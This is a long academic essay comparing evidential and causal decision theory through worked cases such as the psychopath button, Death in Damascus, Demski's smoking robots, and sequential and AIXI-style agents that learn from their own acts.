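So far Paul has learned about his type only from what he expects to do. Perhaps he could look for malice in himself before deciding, as Susan looked for a craving. Suppose psychopathy leads people to press only by making them feel malice, and Paul can always tell whether he feels it. Whether he feels malice then screens off his type from his act, so EDT and CDT agree. If he is a psychopath with probability 0.95 given malice and 0.05 without it, both rules tell him to refrain if he feels malice and to press if he doesn't.

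When Susan introspected perfectly, EDT recommended smoking regardless of what she found. Paul's introspection matters more, because what he should do under either rule depends on what he finds. It could move an EDT agent from not pressing the button, which most people find obviously right, to pressing it, which Egan calls irrational. That change seems less strange if Paul knows he is free of malice, but few people would be sure enough of this about themselves to risk their lives on it.

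Judging by these numbers, he shouldn't press. Suppose Paul's introspection gives him an imperfect report of whether he is malicious, and that each report is equally common in those who press and those who refrain, both among psychopaths and among other people. Given that he presses, the odds that he is a psychopath are 19 to 1. Pressing is worthwhile only if those odds fall below 1 to 9, so a report of no malice would have to be more than 171 times as common among other people as among psychopaths. If the report is equally accurate for both groups, it must be right more than 99.4 per cent of the time.

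CDT's recommendation to press remains stable only if the report passes the same threshold. Once it does, pressing looks better to Paul even when he is certain he will press, and the tie disappears.

A report of malice can be much less accurate and still make refraining the better choice under CDT, even if Paul is certain that he will refrain. Given that he refrains, the odds that he is a psychopath are 1 to 19, and pressing becomes a bad idea once they rise above 1 to 9. A report that is right 68 per cent of the time raises them that far.

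In a note, *Egan and Agents* raises the possibility that Paul already has such a report, since it may be hard to consider killing all psychopaths seriously without starting to wonder about oneself. The note responds by citing Lewis, who thought that indecisive and self-deceived people can't learn as much about themselves by imagining a choice as by making it. If the button seems a poor example of this, the note suggests, a better one could replace it.

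Paul may also notice a tendency to press or to refrain, but this is less helpful than noticing malice. Suppose he follows EDT and finds that he tends to refrain. This suggests that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing now looks better. But noticing that he now favours pressing gives him reason to think he is a psychopath after all, and refraining looks better again. *Egan and Agents* suggests that he would waver like this indefinitely, and proposes using its averaged probabilities to stop. The wavering arises because his tendency changes whenever he draws a conclusion from it. Malice doesn't cause this problem if it stays the same while he deliberates.

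### Death in Damascus

Paul can at least refrain safely, but in an older case from Gibbard and Harper, neither act is safe. A man in Damascus knows he has an appointment with Death, and he can stay or go to Aleppo. Death is good at predicting where people will be and has written the meeting place in his appointment book. Deciding on either city gives the man evidence that Death will be there.

In Khan's version, Tereza values survival at 10 and the journey costs her 1.

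| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, whether Tereza stays or flees. Under EDT, the expected value of staying is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and that of fleeing is 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9. She will almost certainly die either way, so under EDT she should stay and spare herself the journey.

Under CDT, staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9(1 − x) − x, or 9 − 10x, where x is her overall probability that Death is in Aleppo. The two are equal when x is 0.45. Becoming confident that she will stay lowers x and makes fleeing look better, while becoming confident that she will flee does the reverse. Gibbard and Harper accepted this instability as the right result, since neither act is ratifiable. Joyce's causal agent deliberates until the acts tie.

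Khan gives the balanced probability of fleeing as 0.474, with Death 99 per cent reliable. Her payoffs seem to give a slightly lower figure. If Tereza flees with probability p, then

x = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p

and setting x to 0.45 gives p = (0.45 − 0.01) / 0.98, which is about 0.449. Khan's argument doesn't depend on which figure is right, because it needs only that there is a single balanced value.

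When the acts tie, CDT assigns each a value of 4.5, which is strange for someone almost certain to die. If Tereza now stays for reasons that Death could foresee, she has a one in a hundred chance of surviving, given her evidence.

She could do much better by tossing a fair coin, provided that Death can't predict how it lands. If Death is in Damascus, the coin gives her an average of 0 and 9, and if he is in Aleppo, an average of 10 and −1. Both are 4.5. So EDT would pay up to 4.4 for the use of a coin. CDT would pay nothing, because at every value of x, either staying or fleeing is already worth at least 4.5. This seems a serious mark against CDT, given that the coin raises her chance of survival from one in a hundred to one in two. (Ahmed's paper *Dicing with Death*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, is one of several that use unstable cases against CDT.)

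A causal decision theorist can say that a free coin toss may still be ratifiable. With no travel cost, this requires Tereza to think that Death is equally likely to be in either city if she tosses. With Khan's payoffs, she must think the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she tosses is exactly 0.45. At any other probability, going straight to one of the cities is better according to CDT than letting the coin decide.

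### Where the two probabilities meet

Khan asks whether self-knowledge, which in Huttegger's model brought EDT into agreement with CDT in Newcomb's problem, would also make Tereza agree with Joyce's causal agent. Write s for her probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f for the same probability given that she flees. EDT values staying at 10s and fleeing at 9 − 10f. She is indifferent when

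10s = 9 − 10f, that is, when s + f = 0.9.

Staying looks better if the sum is higher, and fleeing if it is lower. In general, if survival is worth a, death is worth b and fleeing costs c, the two options look equally good when the sum equals (a − b − c) / (a − b), or 1 − c / (a − b). A more expensive journey lowers this threshold, so Tereza has to be surer that Death is in Damascus before she buys the ticket.

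In Newcomb's problem, the agent was indifferent when the two probabilities differed by a certain amount. Growing self-knowledge shrank the difference to zero, so it had to pass through that amount, whatever value the two probabilities ended up sharing. In Tereza's case, self-knowledge also makes s and f equal, but this doesn't determine their sum.

| Where s and f meet | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | EDT's recommendation |
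|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 | Flee |
| 0.40 | 4 | 5 | Flee |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Either |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4 | Stay |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 | Stay |

Huttegger's model doesn't specify where s and f meet. Khan thinks they most plausibly move at the same rate and meet halfway, because both reflect Death's reliability and Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum then never changes, so she ends with the same recommendation she started with. If s starts at 0.01 and f at 0.99, the sum stays at 1 and she becomes certain that she will stay.

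This result holds beyond the example. If Death is equally reliable whether Tereza stays or flees, s and f always add up to 1. The threshold is below 1 whenever the journey makes her any worse off, so on Khan's route she always stays. She ends up fleeing only if Death is worse at predicting one of the acts. For example, if f began at 0.85, the sum would be 0.86, the probabilities would meet at 0.43, and fleeing would be worth 4.7 against 4.3 for staying.

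To finish where Joyce's agent does, Tereza would need s and f to meet at exactly 0.45 when her probability of fleeing is the balanced one. On Khan's route, this happens only if she starts with both the right sum and the right probability of fleeing, in which case deliberation has done nothing. On other routes, it requires precise timing. Khan says a reconciliation reached this way "appears forced."

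But it isn't obvious that self-knowledge should take her to the halfway point. At 0.5 Tereza no longer treats her act as a sign of where Death is, but she has learned nothing about what he saw in her. Suppose he made his appointment based on her first inclination. If she notices that it was to stay, both s and f should move to about 0.01, and she should flee. If she notices that it was to flee, both should move to about 0.99, and she should stay. Under either rule, introspection gives her a 99 per cent chance of surviving. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that noticed its first inclination gained only a thousand dollars by acting on that knowledge.

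If Death foresaw her whole deliberation, she can't count on this and would do better to toss the coin, because any new conclusion she reaches may be the one he wrote down.

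## The smoking robots: agents that learn their desires only from what they do

Paul doubted his own character and Tereza didn't know where Death was waiting, but both knew what they wanted. An agent might not know even that. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski was looking for a good reason to prefer CDT to EDT, and he described robots that act on their desires without any beliefs about what those desires are.

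Demski found no such reason in Newcomb's problem, because he counts taking both boxes as a mistake, or in the letter about the scandal, because an EDT agent that settles its policy before any letter arrives will refuse to pay. That left the smoking lesion, which he considered ill-posed because agents following EDT would never produce its statistics. In his version, the robots' own choices produce the statistics.

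### Desires that a robot uses but cannot see

Each robot has two parts. One holds its beliefs, such as how likely a robot that smokes is to die. The other holds its utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. To make a choice, the second part takes the beliefs from the first, calculates the value of each act by EDT or CDT, and carries out the better one. The first part has no access to the utility function or the calculation, so it learns only what the robot did.

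This design blocks the tickle defence, because a robot that wants to smoke has no feeling it could notice before it acts. Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, but he thinks it is a realistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time and a reasonable model of one kind of human ignorance. For example, someone who has turned down every promotion may want a quiet life without realising it.

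A factory makes equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because cigarettes cost money. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys exactly those robots, whether or not they smoke. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list, so a robot can't learn its type from its serial number.

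| | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

Half of these outcomes never happen, because the hunter destroys every smoke-lover and nobody else. They still enter the calculations, since no robot knows which type it is.

### What the robots do

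With a small fixed probability ε, the exploration rate, a robot explores by acting at random instead of following its calculation. For simplicity, suppose that a random act is always the one the calculation rejected. Some robots of each type then smoke no matter what the calculations recommend, so the probability that a smoker is a smoke-lover is always defined.

Let x be the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it smokes, and y the same probability given that it abstains. A smoke-lover following EDT values the two acts at

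V(smoke) = 10 − 100x

V(abstain) = −100y

so it smokes if x exceeds y by less than 0.1. A non-lover would smoke only if x were lower than y by more than 0.01, and this never happens, because smoke-lovers always have more reason to smoke than non-lovers do.

If smoke-lovers smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover. x and y would both be one half, so smoking would be worth −40 and abstaining −50, and all the smoke-lovers would start to smoke. But if they all smoked, x would be close to 1 and y close to 0. Smoking would then be worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so they would all stop.

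The stable result lies in between. Nearly every robot abstains, so y stays close to one half and abstaining is worth −50. Smoking is worth the same when x is 0.6. Non-lovers smoke with probability ε, so if smoke-lovers smoke with probability p,

x = p / (p + ε) = 0.6, which gives p = 1.5ε.

With an exploration rate of one in a thousand and 100,000 robots of each type, about 100 non-lovers and 150 smoke-lovers smoke. (Demski suggests a little noise in the robots' calculations to explain how smoke-lovers that find the two acts equally good end up smoking at this particular rate.)

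A smoke-lover following CDT uses a probability of one half that the hunter is coming, whichever act it considers. Smoking is then worth −40 and abstaining −50, so it smokes. After smoking, it can be nearly certain that the hunter is coming, but that wouldn't have changed its choice, since smoking is better by 10 at every probability of his coming.

The smoke-lovers die whether they follow CDT or EDT. Those that follow CDT smoke first and end up with −90, while nearly all of those that follow EDT abstain and end up with −100. One-boxers often challenge two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich, and here the same argument favors CDT over EDT.

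The result doesn't depend on equal numbers. One commenter on Demski's post worked out the general case and checked it with a simulation. Let n be the share of smoke-lovers. While n is below 90 per cent, y stays close to n, the two acts are worth the same when x is n + 0.1, and the same steps as before give

p / ε = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²).

Above 90 per cent, smoking can't be worth less than −90, however strongly it indicates a smoke-lover, and if nearly everybody abstained then abstaining would be worth less than that. Smoke-lovers therefore begin to smoke regularly, which makes abstaining better news than it was. The acts tie when y has fallen to 0.9, and this happens when

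p = 10 − 9/n.

| Share of smoke-lovers | How often they smoke | Smoke-lover, given smoking | Value of either act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 × exploration rate | 0.2 | −10 |
| 50% | 1.5 × exploration rate | 0.6 | −50 |
| 80% | 2.25 × exploration rate | 0.9 | −80 |
| 95% | 53% of the time | about 1 | −90 |
| 99% | 91% of the time | about 1 | −90 |

Under EDT, smoke-lovers therefore miss almost all the pleasure of smoking when they make up less than 90 per cent of the robots, but very little of it when nearly every robot is a smoke-lover. The threshold depends on the payoffs, so if smoking were worth 40 to a smoke-lover, regular smoking would begin when smoke-lovers made up 60 per cent.

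### Choosing a policy in advance

An EDT agent can often avoid paying for good news by choosing its policy before it learns anything, which is how it escapes the researcher who writes about the scandal. Demski argues that his robots can't use the same remedy. The researcher's letter arrives after the agent has had time to plan, but a robot has its utility function from the moment it is switched on, so that function influences whichever policy it picks. Choosing a policy of smoking is therefore as good evidence that the robot loves smoking as smoking itself would be.

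One commenter thought that this depends on what a policy may contain. If the policy is a complete program that the robot writes for itself, Demski is right. But suppose the program can use the robot's real utility function, even though the robot never learns what that function is. Each robot could then replace itself with a successor that follows CDT and uses that function. If robots of both types did so, switching would not be evidence of a robot's type, and afterwards only the smoke-lovers would smoke.

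The objection is that non-lovers wouldn't want to switch. A non-lover doesn't know that it is one, so it thinks there is an even chance that it is a smoke-lover whose successor will smoke, and it scores that smoking at −1. If switching revealed nothing, a non-lover would therefore value switching at −50.5 and not switching at −50. A smoke-lover would score the same possible smoking at +10 and value switching at −45.

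Smoke-lovers would then switch more often, and switching would become bad news. If a robot that switches is a smoke-lover with probability x, a smoke-lover values switching at −90x, which equals −50 when x is about 0.56. To keep x at that level, smoke-lovers can switch at only 1.25 times the exploration rate, so the original problem returns with slightly different numbers. A non-lover might prefer to write a dislike of smoking directly into its successor, but that would also reveal its type.

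The commenter who had proposed the switch accepted this and added that the problem gets even stranger if robots can reconsider later, because a robot then has reason not to trust its future self.

### The reply that the calculation is inconsistent

Another commenter blames the way the robots score outcomes, not EDT. A smoke-lover isn't sure that it is a smoke-lover, but it scores smoking at +10 even in the case where it isn't one. If it weren't one, it would score smoking at −1. Its probabilities reflect uncertainty about its desires, while its utilities assume that it knows them. It therefore treats its act as evidence about its desires while still relying on those desires to score the act.

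A consistent robot would score each possibility by the desires it would have in it:

V(smoke) = −90x − 1 × (1 − x)

V(abstain) = −100y + 0 × (1 − y).

Robots of both types now do the same calculation, so they smoke equally often, and smoking is no evidence of a robot's type. With equal numbers of each type, smoking is worth −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot smokes. Smoking also has the higher value under CDT, scored in the same way.

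It is sometimes right to judge a possibility by desires one wouldn't have in it. Someone considering a pill that would make him enjoy cruelty, for example, should judge the cruelty by the desires he has now. But no robot is about to change its desires. A smoke-lover that scores "I smoke and the hunter spares me" at +10 is scoring a situation that can't arise, because the hunter spares only robots that don't enjoy smoking. The commenter therefore seems right that the calculation is confused.

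However, the correction also makes the non-lovers smoke, and each of them loses 1 by it. Across all the robots, the consistent ones average −45.5. Demski's causal robots, whose calculation is just as confused, average −45, because only the ones that enjoy smoking do it. Their utility functions influence their choices in a way that their beliefs can't, and consistent scoring loses this benefit. If fewer than one robot in eleven were a smoke-lover, the consistent robots would all abstain, and the few smoke-lovers among them would miss the enjoyment of smoking.

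The reply therefore removes EDT's special difficulty, but it leaves the robots no better off than Demski's causal ones. A defender of CDT could also repeat Lewis's demand that a decision theory give good advice to agents that don't know their own desires. CDT has done better on that test so far, since the smoke-lovers who followed it got their cigarettes despite the confusion.

### Payoffs on which CDT goes wrong

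The same commenter constructed a case to show that CDT can do badly with such robots too. The hunter and his list are unchanged, but no robot cares whether it lives. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy and then terribly sick, so it is worth doing only if the hunter comes before the sickness. A non-lover hates smoking in any case.

| | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
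| Non-lover smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Either type abstains | 0 | 0 |

Suppose again that half the robots are smoke-lovers. A smoke-lover following CDT values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers would want to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly one of them and the hunter is almost certainly coming. It therefore values smoking at about +10, and smokes. The hunter comes for both robots, as he does for all smoke-lovers, and the EDT robot ends up 10 better off than the CDT robot.

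A larger share of smoke-lovers helps CDT only with some payoffs. If 99 per cent of robots were smoke-lovers, CDT would recommend smoking with these payoffs, but it would recommend abstaining again if smoking and surviving were worth less than −990. For any share below 100 per cent, a low enough payoff for smoking and surviving makes CDT recommend abstaining.

However, EDT's success depends on what the other robots do. When the robots explore, a smoke-lover smokes only if x is above 0.9, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke more than nine times as often as non-lovers. If they already do, they will continue. But if smoke-lovers have so far smoked only by accident, x is one half, smoking is worth −40 under EDT as well, and they keep abstaining. A population of evidential robots could stay in that state indefinitely, because smoking becomes a reliable sign of being a smoke-lover only once other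 smoke-lovers choose to smoke.

Consistent scoring removes the success. Every robot would value smoking at 10x − 100(1 − x). Since they would all act alike, x would be one half and smoking would be worth −45, so they would all abstain. A defender of EDT who uses the inconsistency reply to dismiss the original robots therefore can't also use these payoffs as evidence against CDT. The commenter offered both arguments, but they are better taken as alternatives.

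### The magic sword

The magic sword story responds to this case and is meant to show that CDT was right. It keeps the same structure but corrects one payoff, because a non-lover that smokes and then dies has no time to get sick and should score the outcome at 0. Nobody in the kingdom knows whether they are good or evil. A good person values taking the sword at +10 if they are good and −90 if they are evil, while an evil person values it at 0 and −100.

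A good person following CDT takes the sword only if more than nine in ten people are good. The commenter who tells the story considers this plainly correct for people who can't introspect. A good person who can introspect would learn that the sword is safe from a warm glow, which comes from their own calculation of what the sword is worth. Demski's robots can't receive this information.

The less cautious kingdom does better, though the retelling makes caution look attractive. Suppose a kingdom has 100 good people and 900 evil ones. If they all follow CDT, nobody takes the sword on purpose. If they all follow EDT and the good people are in the habit of taking it, the 100 good people gain 10 each, and an evil person takes it only by accident. A good person who follows EDT doesn't need the warm glow, because they rely on the public fact that nearly everyone who takes the sword is good. They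 can know this without knowing anything about themselves.

Accidents can still justify leaving the sword alone. With an exploration rate of one in a hundred, about 99 good people and 9 evil ones would take it, so a taker would be good with probability 0.92, and a good person would value taking it at only about 1.7. If less than about 8 per cent of the kingdom were good, good people following EDT would also leave it alone. The commenter's intuition is therefore sound for a kingdom with enough evil people and frequent enough accidents, and perhaps for any kingdom where the good people aren't yet in the habit of taking the sword.

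### Rules meant to handle both cases

Demski called the reversed payoffs an excellent example and tried to find a rule that would get both cases right. He wanted robots that, like CDT agents, don't think they can control their desires by acting, but that, like EDT agents, still use what an act reveals.

Demski proposed his rule only for choices between two acts. The robot treats each act as evidence about its own type, then holds the resulting probability fixed and calculates how much better that act is than the alternative. This difference is the act's *gain*, and the robot performs the act with the larger gain. Gallow and Barnett's degrees of ratifiability, which imply that Paul should not press the button, use the same measure.

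The rule handles the original robots well. For a smoke-lover, smoking has a gain of 10 and abstaining a gain of −10, because the danger from the hunter is the same on both sides of each comparison. Demski thought that with the reversed payoffs, smoking would have a gain of 10 and abstaining a gain of 0, so the smoke-lover would still smoke.

The commenter who had devised those payoffs found a mistake in the second figure. If a robot abstains, it is a smoke-lover with probability y, and smoking instead would have been worth

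10y − 90(1 − y) = 100y − 90

to it, judged by a smoke-lover's desires. Abstaining is worth 0, so its gain is 90 − 100y. This is larger than 10 unless y is above 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, y can't be above one half, because smoke-lovers never smoke less often than non-lovers. The gain from abstaining is therefore at least 40, and the robot abstains.

If all the smoke-lovers smoked, the result would be even more lopsided. An abstainer would almost certainly be a non-lover, safe from the hunter, and the gain from abstaining would be close to 90. Demski accepted that the rule achieved less than he had thought. The same commenter compared the rule with Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory, published in 2013, and suspected that it would share a fault Ahmed had found in that theory: it can rank A above B and B above C but not A above C.

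By October 2017 Demski was using a rule closer to Jeffrey's. A robot may perform an act if CDT still ranks that act best after the robot treats its own choice of the act as evidence. In the original case, smoke-lovers must smoke and the others must abstain. With the reversed payoffs, a smoke-lover may do either. If it is going to smoke, it is almost certainly on the hunter's list, and smoking is worth about 10. If it is going to abstain, it has at most an even chance of being on the list, so smoking instead would be worth −40 or less. The rule permits the better act but doesn't require it, and Demski had no satisfactory way to choose between the two stable answers.

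He also found a more everyday example of CDT ignoring useful evidence. A football fan can never remember which team she supports, but she knows that when she buys a mug on impulse, it is nearly always her team's. Suppose there are ten teams, the right mug is worth 10 to her and a wrong one −10, and her impulse is right 95 per cent of the time. EDT values buying a mug on impulse at 9. CDT gives each mug a one in ten chance of being right, whichever she buys, so it values buying at −8 and she buys nothing. It is hard to believe that she should ignore her good record. The example also requires only a desire that she can act on but can't recall, with no hunter or strange list.

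### How ignorant an agent has to be

Demski's robots lack all introspection, but one commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* thought a better-built agent could fall into the same trap. The commenter described an agent considering a mission. Success is worth 100, failure −1,000, and not trying 0. The agent begins with an even chance of success. It can run a computation that will change this chance to either 1 per cent or 99 per cent, but doing so subtracts 10 from the value of the outcome.

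Under CDT, the agent should run the computation and then try only if the answer is 99 per cent. This is worth

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5

while trying without the computation is worth −450. The commenter argued that an agent following EDT would be tempted to skip the computation. If such agents try only when the answer is 99 per cent, then trying is a sign that the answer was 99 per cent, and on that assumption the mission is worth 89.

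The reply was that this misdescribes EDT. An agent following EDT uses everything it knows, including that it hasn't run the computation, so it considers how well agents do when they try without computing. If agents do this only when exploring, they succeed half the time and average −450, so the agent runs the computation. After some resistance, the commenter agreed that the example conflated two ways of dividing the process into acts and computations, but still thought it a fair indication of how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT recommend different actions.

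Demski went on to argue that CDT and EDT agree much more often than people suppose. In *CDT=EDT?*, which introduces a series of posts on the subject, he reports that from mid-2017 he found grounds to reject every argument that had seemed to him to favour CDT, and began to argue that the two are the same theory in the cases of primary interest. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (abramdemski, 2018), he says the remaining assumption he finds hardest to accept is that an agent really controls its act when it decides to act at random with chosen probabilities.

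The smoking robots show why it would matter if an agent knew its own probabilities. In the stable state, a smoke-lover smokes with probability 1.5ε and a non-lover with probability ε. Smoking once is evidence to a robot that it is a smoke-lover only because it doesn't know which probability is its own. If it knew, it could work out its type and would learn nothing more from smoking on a particular day. It can't look up its probability, but it could estimate it from a long enough record of its past choices.

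### Verdicts and reasons

The people who discussed the robots often judged decision theories by whether they gave the answer that seemed right. Demski introduced the case as one that CDT solves correctly, the commenter with the reversed payoffs wrote that EDT rightly chooses smoking there, and the sword was meant to make the opposite answer obvious. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects to this way of arguing and lists Demski's post among its examples. On this view, to conclude that one should smoke is to claim that there are decisive reasons for smoking, so the feeling that smoking is correct can't be a further reason, and a theory gains no support by matching that feeling.

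DiGiovanni allows that such feelings can help people find reasons, which they should then judge on their own merits. He also considers the defence that a strong feeling may track reasons nobody can yet state. He answers that people get very little feedback on whether their feelings do this in such puzzles, so the burden of proof lies with those who trust the feelings. That seems fair for the robot and hunter cases, since nobody has experience with anything like them.

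He also denies that we can settle the matter by asking which theory performs best, since the theories disagree about what it means to perform well under uncertainty. That is a reason for caution in comparing −90 with −100 for the two groups of smoke-lovers. But the hunter destroys every smoke-lover under either rule, so it is hard to see what the evidential ones gain by not smoking.

In the original case, the robot has a good reason to smoke that doesn't rest on a verdict: the hunter's list is already complete, and abstaining won't remove anyone from it. This is still true when the payoffs are reversed, but it no longer settles what a smoke-lover should do, because smoking is then worthwhile only if the robot's number is on the list. The robot has to form a view about whether it is, and participants in the discussion disagreed about whether it may use the fact that it is about to smoke as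 evidence.

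## Learning one's own policy from a record of past actions

The smoking robots chose without considering their past actions. An agent that remembers what it did has evidence about its type before it chooses, and both EDT and CDT let it use that evidence. They disagree only about whether to also weigh what the next act would reveal about the agent's type, so the difference between them depends on how much that act could add to the record.

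### Five requests for help

Here is an invented example. A man's neighbour sometimes asks him for help. Kind people help with probability 0.8 and unkind people with probability 0.3. The man can't feel which type he is, and he thinks the two are equally likely. At the first request,

P(kind | help) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73

P(kind | refuse) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.22

Now suppose the neighbour has asked five times and the man has helped four times. Each time he helped, the odds that he is kind were multiplied by 8/3, and his one refusal multiplied them by 2/7. They now stand at about 14.4 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If he helps again the probability will be 0.97, and if he refuses it will be 0.80. The difference between these two probabilities is 0.17, down from 0.51 before he had any record.

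The gap affects his choice only if something he wants depends on his type. Suppose that last week an aunt who never misjudges character left him 100 in her will if he is kind and nothing if he isn't, and that helping costs him 20. CDT recommends refusing, with or without a record. At the first request, EDT favours helping by about 51 − 20 = 31. After five requests, EDT favours refusing by about 3, so it now agrees with CDT because of the record, as it would because of a tickle.

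| Helped | Probability kind | If he helps again | If he refuses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.015 |
| 12 of 15 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9988 | 0.001 |
| 9 of 16 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Unlike an accurate tickle, a record of past actions narrows the gap without closing it completely. With the prizes in Newcomb's problem, EDT takes both boxes only if the gap is below 0.001, and even a record of twelve helpful acts in fifteen leaves it slightly above that. A long record can also be uninformative. Someone who has helped nine times in sixteen learns almost nothing about his type, because about one person in fifty of either type would produce exactly that record. If the types behave almost alike, the record has to be very long. At an exploration rate of one in a thousand, a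 smoking robot would typically need about 27,000 recorded choices to be 95 per cent sure of its type.

### When the record misleads

These figures assume that the same policy produced all the acts. Suppose the five requests came years ago, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the man's character has since changed so thoroughly that he is again equally likely to be either type. His probability of being kind is then 0.80, and helping now would raise it to 0.92, while refusing would lower it to 0.54. The gap rises back to 0.38, so under EDT he should help.

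The situations also have to be comparable. Suppose the neighbour made four of the requests in front of the man's employer, where kind and unkind people are equally likely to help, and the man refused the only time nobody was watching. The four helpful acts are then no evidence of whether he is kind, and his probability of being kind is 0.22. No two situations are exactly alike, so he always has to judge which differences matter, and he can't do that from the record alone.

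Finally, he must not have acted for the sake of the record. If he has followed EDT from the start, he helped at the first request because helping was good news, and an unkind man following EDT would have done the same. His helping is then no evidence of kindness. Help he gave only to think well of himself is no evidence of it either.

### Conditioning on an act or on a policy

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies agents that make a series of choices. A hidden state influences both what an agent does and what happens to it. All the agents, including those that use causal decision theory, treat their past acts as evidence about this state.

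Evidential agents also treat acts they haven't yet performed as evidence, in one of two ways. An *action-evidential* agent conditions on its next act. A *policy-evidential* agent conditions on everything it would do for the rest of its life, including in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT has no corresponding split, because a causal agent doesn't count its planned acts as evidence.

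One worked problem involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has an even chance of being infected. It can see a doctor who removes the parasite and lose 4 units of utility, or skip the doctor and lose 10 if it is infected. An agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy, and meets one with probability 0.2 if it is infected. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, so both kinds of evidential agent would leave it alone.

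An action-evidential agent that skips the doctor expects to fall ill without meeting a kitten with probability 0.4. Otherwise it meets a kitten, leaves it alone, and has a 1 in 21 chance of being infected. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −4.3

and the agent pays the doctor. A policy-evidential agent already counts it as good news that it would leave a kitten alone. For this agent skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5, so it stays at home.

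The figure of −3.5 depends on an inconsequential move in the model. An agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still makes a second move, which has no effect on the outcome and has two options, each with probability one half. The formula conditions on a policy by discarding every history in which some act departs from it. It therefore discards half of the histories in which the agent fell ill without meeting a kitten, because in those the agent chose the other option. If the policy's option were practically certain, the same formula would value skipping the doctor at about −5.1, and the agent would pay.

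The idea behind the example still supports staying at home. Among agents that would leave a kitten alone if they met one, a fifth are infected, so skipping the doctor is worth −2. But the formula doesn't express that idea. Everitt and colleagues ask whether a policy-evidential agent could make bad events less likely by planning improbable acts to follow them. They answer no, because the agent usually wouldn't want to carry out such plans when the time came. That reason doesn't apply to an idle gesture, since the agent loses nothing by making it.

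This agent's imagined restraint is also no better as evidence than the help the man gave for the sake of good news. The agent would leave the kitten alone because it follows EDT, and an infected agent following EDT would do the same. Real encounters from before the agent knew any decision theory could be better evidence. If it had met five kittens then and left four alone, its probability of infection would fall to 1 in 65. In that case, action-evidential, policy-evidential and causal agents would all skip the doctor.

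The two kinds of evidential agent also value policies differently when they can look inside the opaque box before choosing. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the policy of looking and then taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains, has a policy-evidential value of $990,000 and an action-evidential value of $500,000. But a policy-evidential agent wouldn't stick to this policy, because once it had seen what was in the box, taking both would be better by $1,000. Both kinds of agent therefore choose not to look.

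### Predicting one's own acts and the world together

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how often each type performs each act. An agent could instead learn this along with everything else, by predicting its own acts the same way it predicts its observations.

This work starts from AIXI, an idealised learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers a large class of environments that computer programs could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the acts with the highest expected reward. It treats its acts as coming from outside the environment, so it learns nothing about itself from them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses a variant called joint AIXI, which uses one distribution to predict the whole alternating sequence of acts and observations.

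Write h for the history so far, a for the act under consideration and e for the next observation. Joint AIXI predicts

P(e | h, a) = Σ wᵢ(h, a) × Pᵢ(e | h, a)

where Pᵢ is the prediction of hypothesis i. The weight wᵢ(h, a) is larger the more probable hypothesis i made the history, including the act a. Considering an act therefore shifts weight towards the hypotheses on which the agent was likely to perform it. With just two hypotheses, "kind and in the will" and "unkind and not in the will", this is the man's calculation about his neighbour. Wyeth and Hutter call the result a kind of action-evidential theory, and they note that it is somewhat short-sighted because it doesn't condition on the acts the agent intends to perform later.

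Predicting its own acts can make an agent worse at predicting its surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that simply copies each act back as the next observation. They prove that for some infinite sequence of acts, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to all the correct observations together shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its acts, and this hypothesis gives the correct observations probability one whatever the acts are.

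Part of the trouble is that joint AIXI's probabilities can sum to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them to sum to one, its probability for the correct next observation approaches one in any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers. Whether this also holds in stochastic environments is an open problem.

The negative result is weaker than it may look because it assumes an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI's choices come from a computation more complex than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes the agent correctly. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce the harmful sequence of actions itself.

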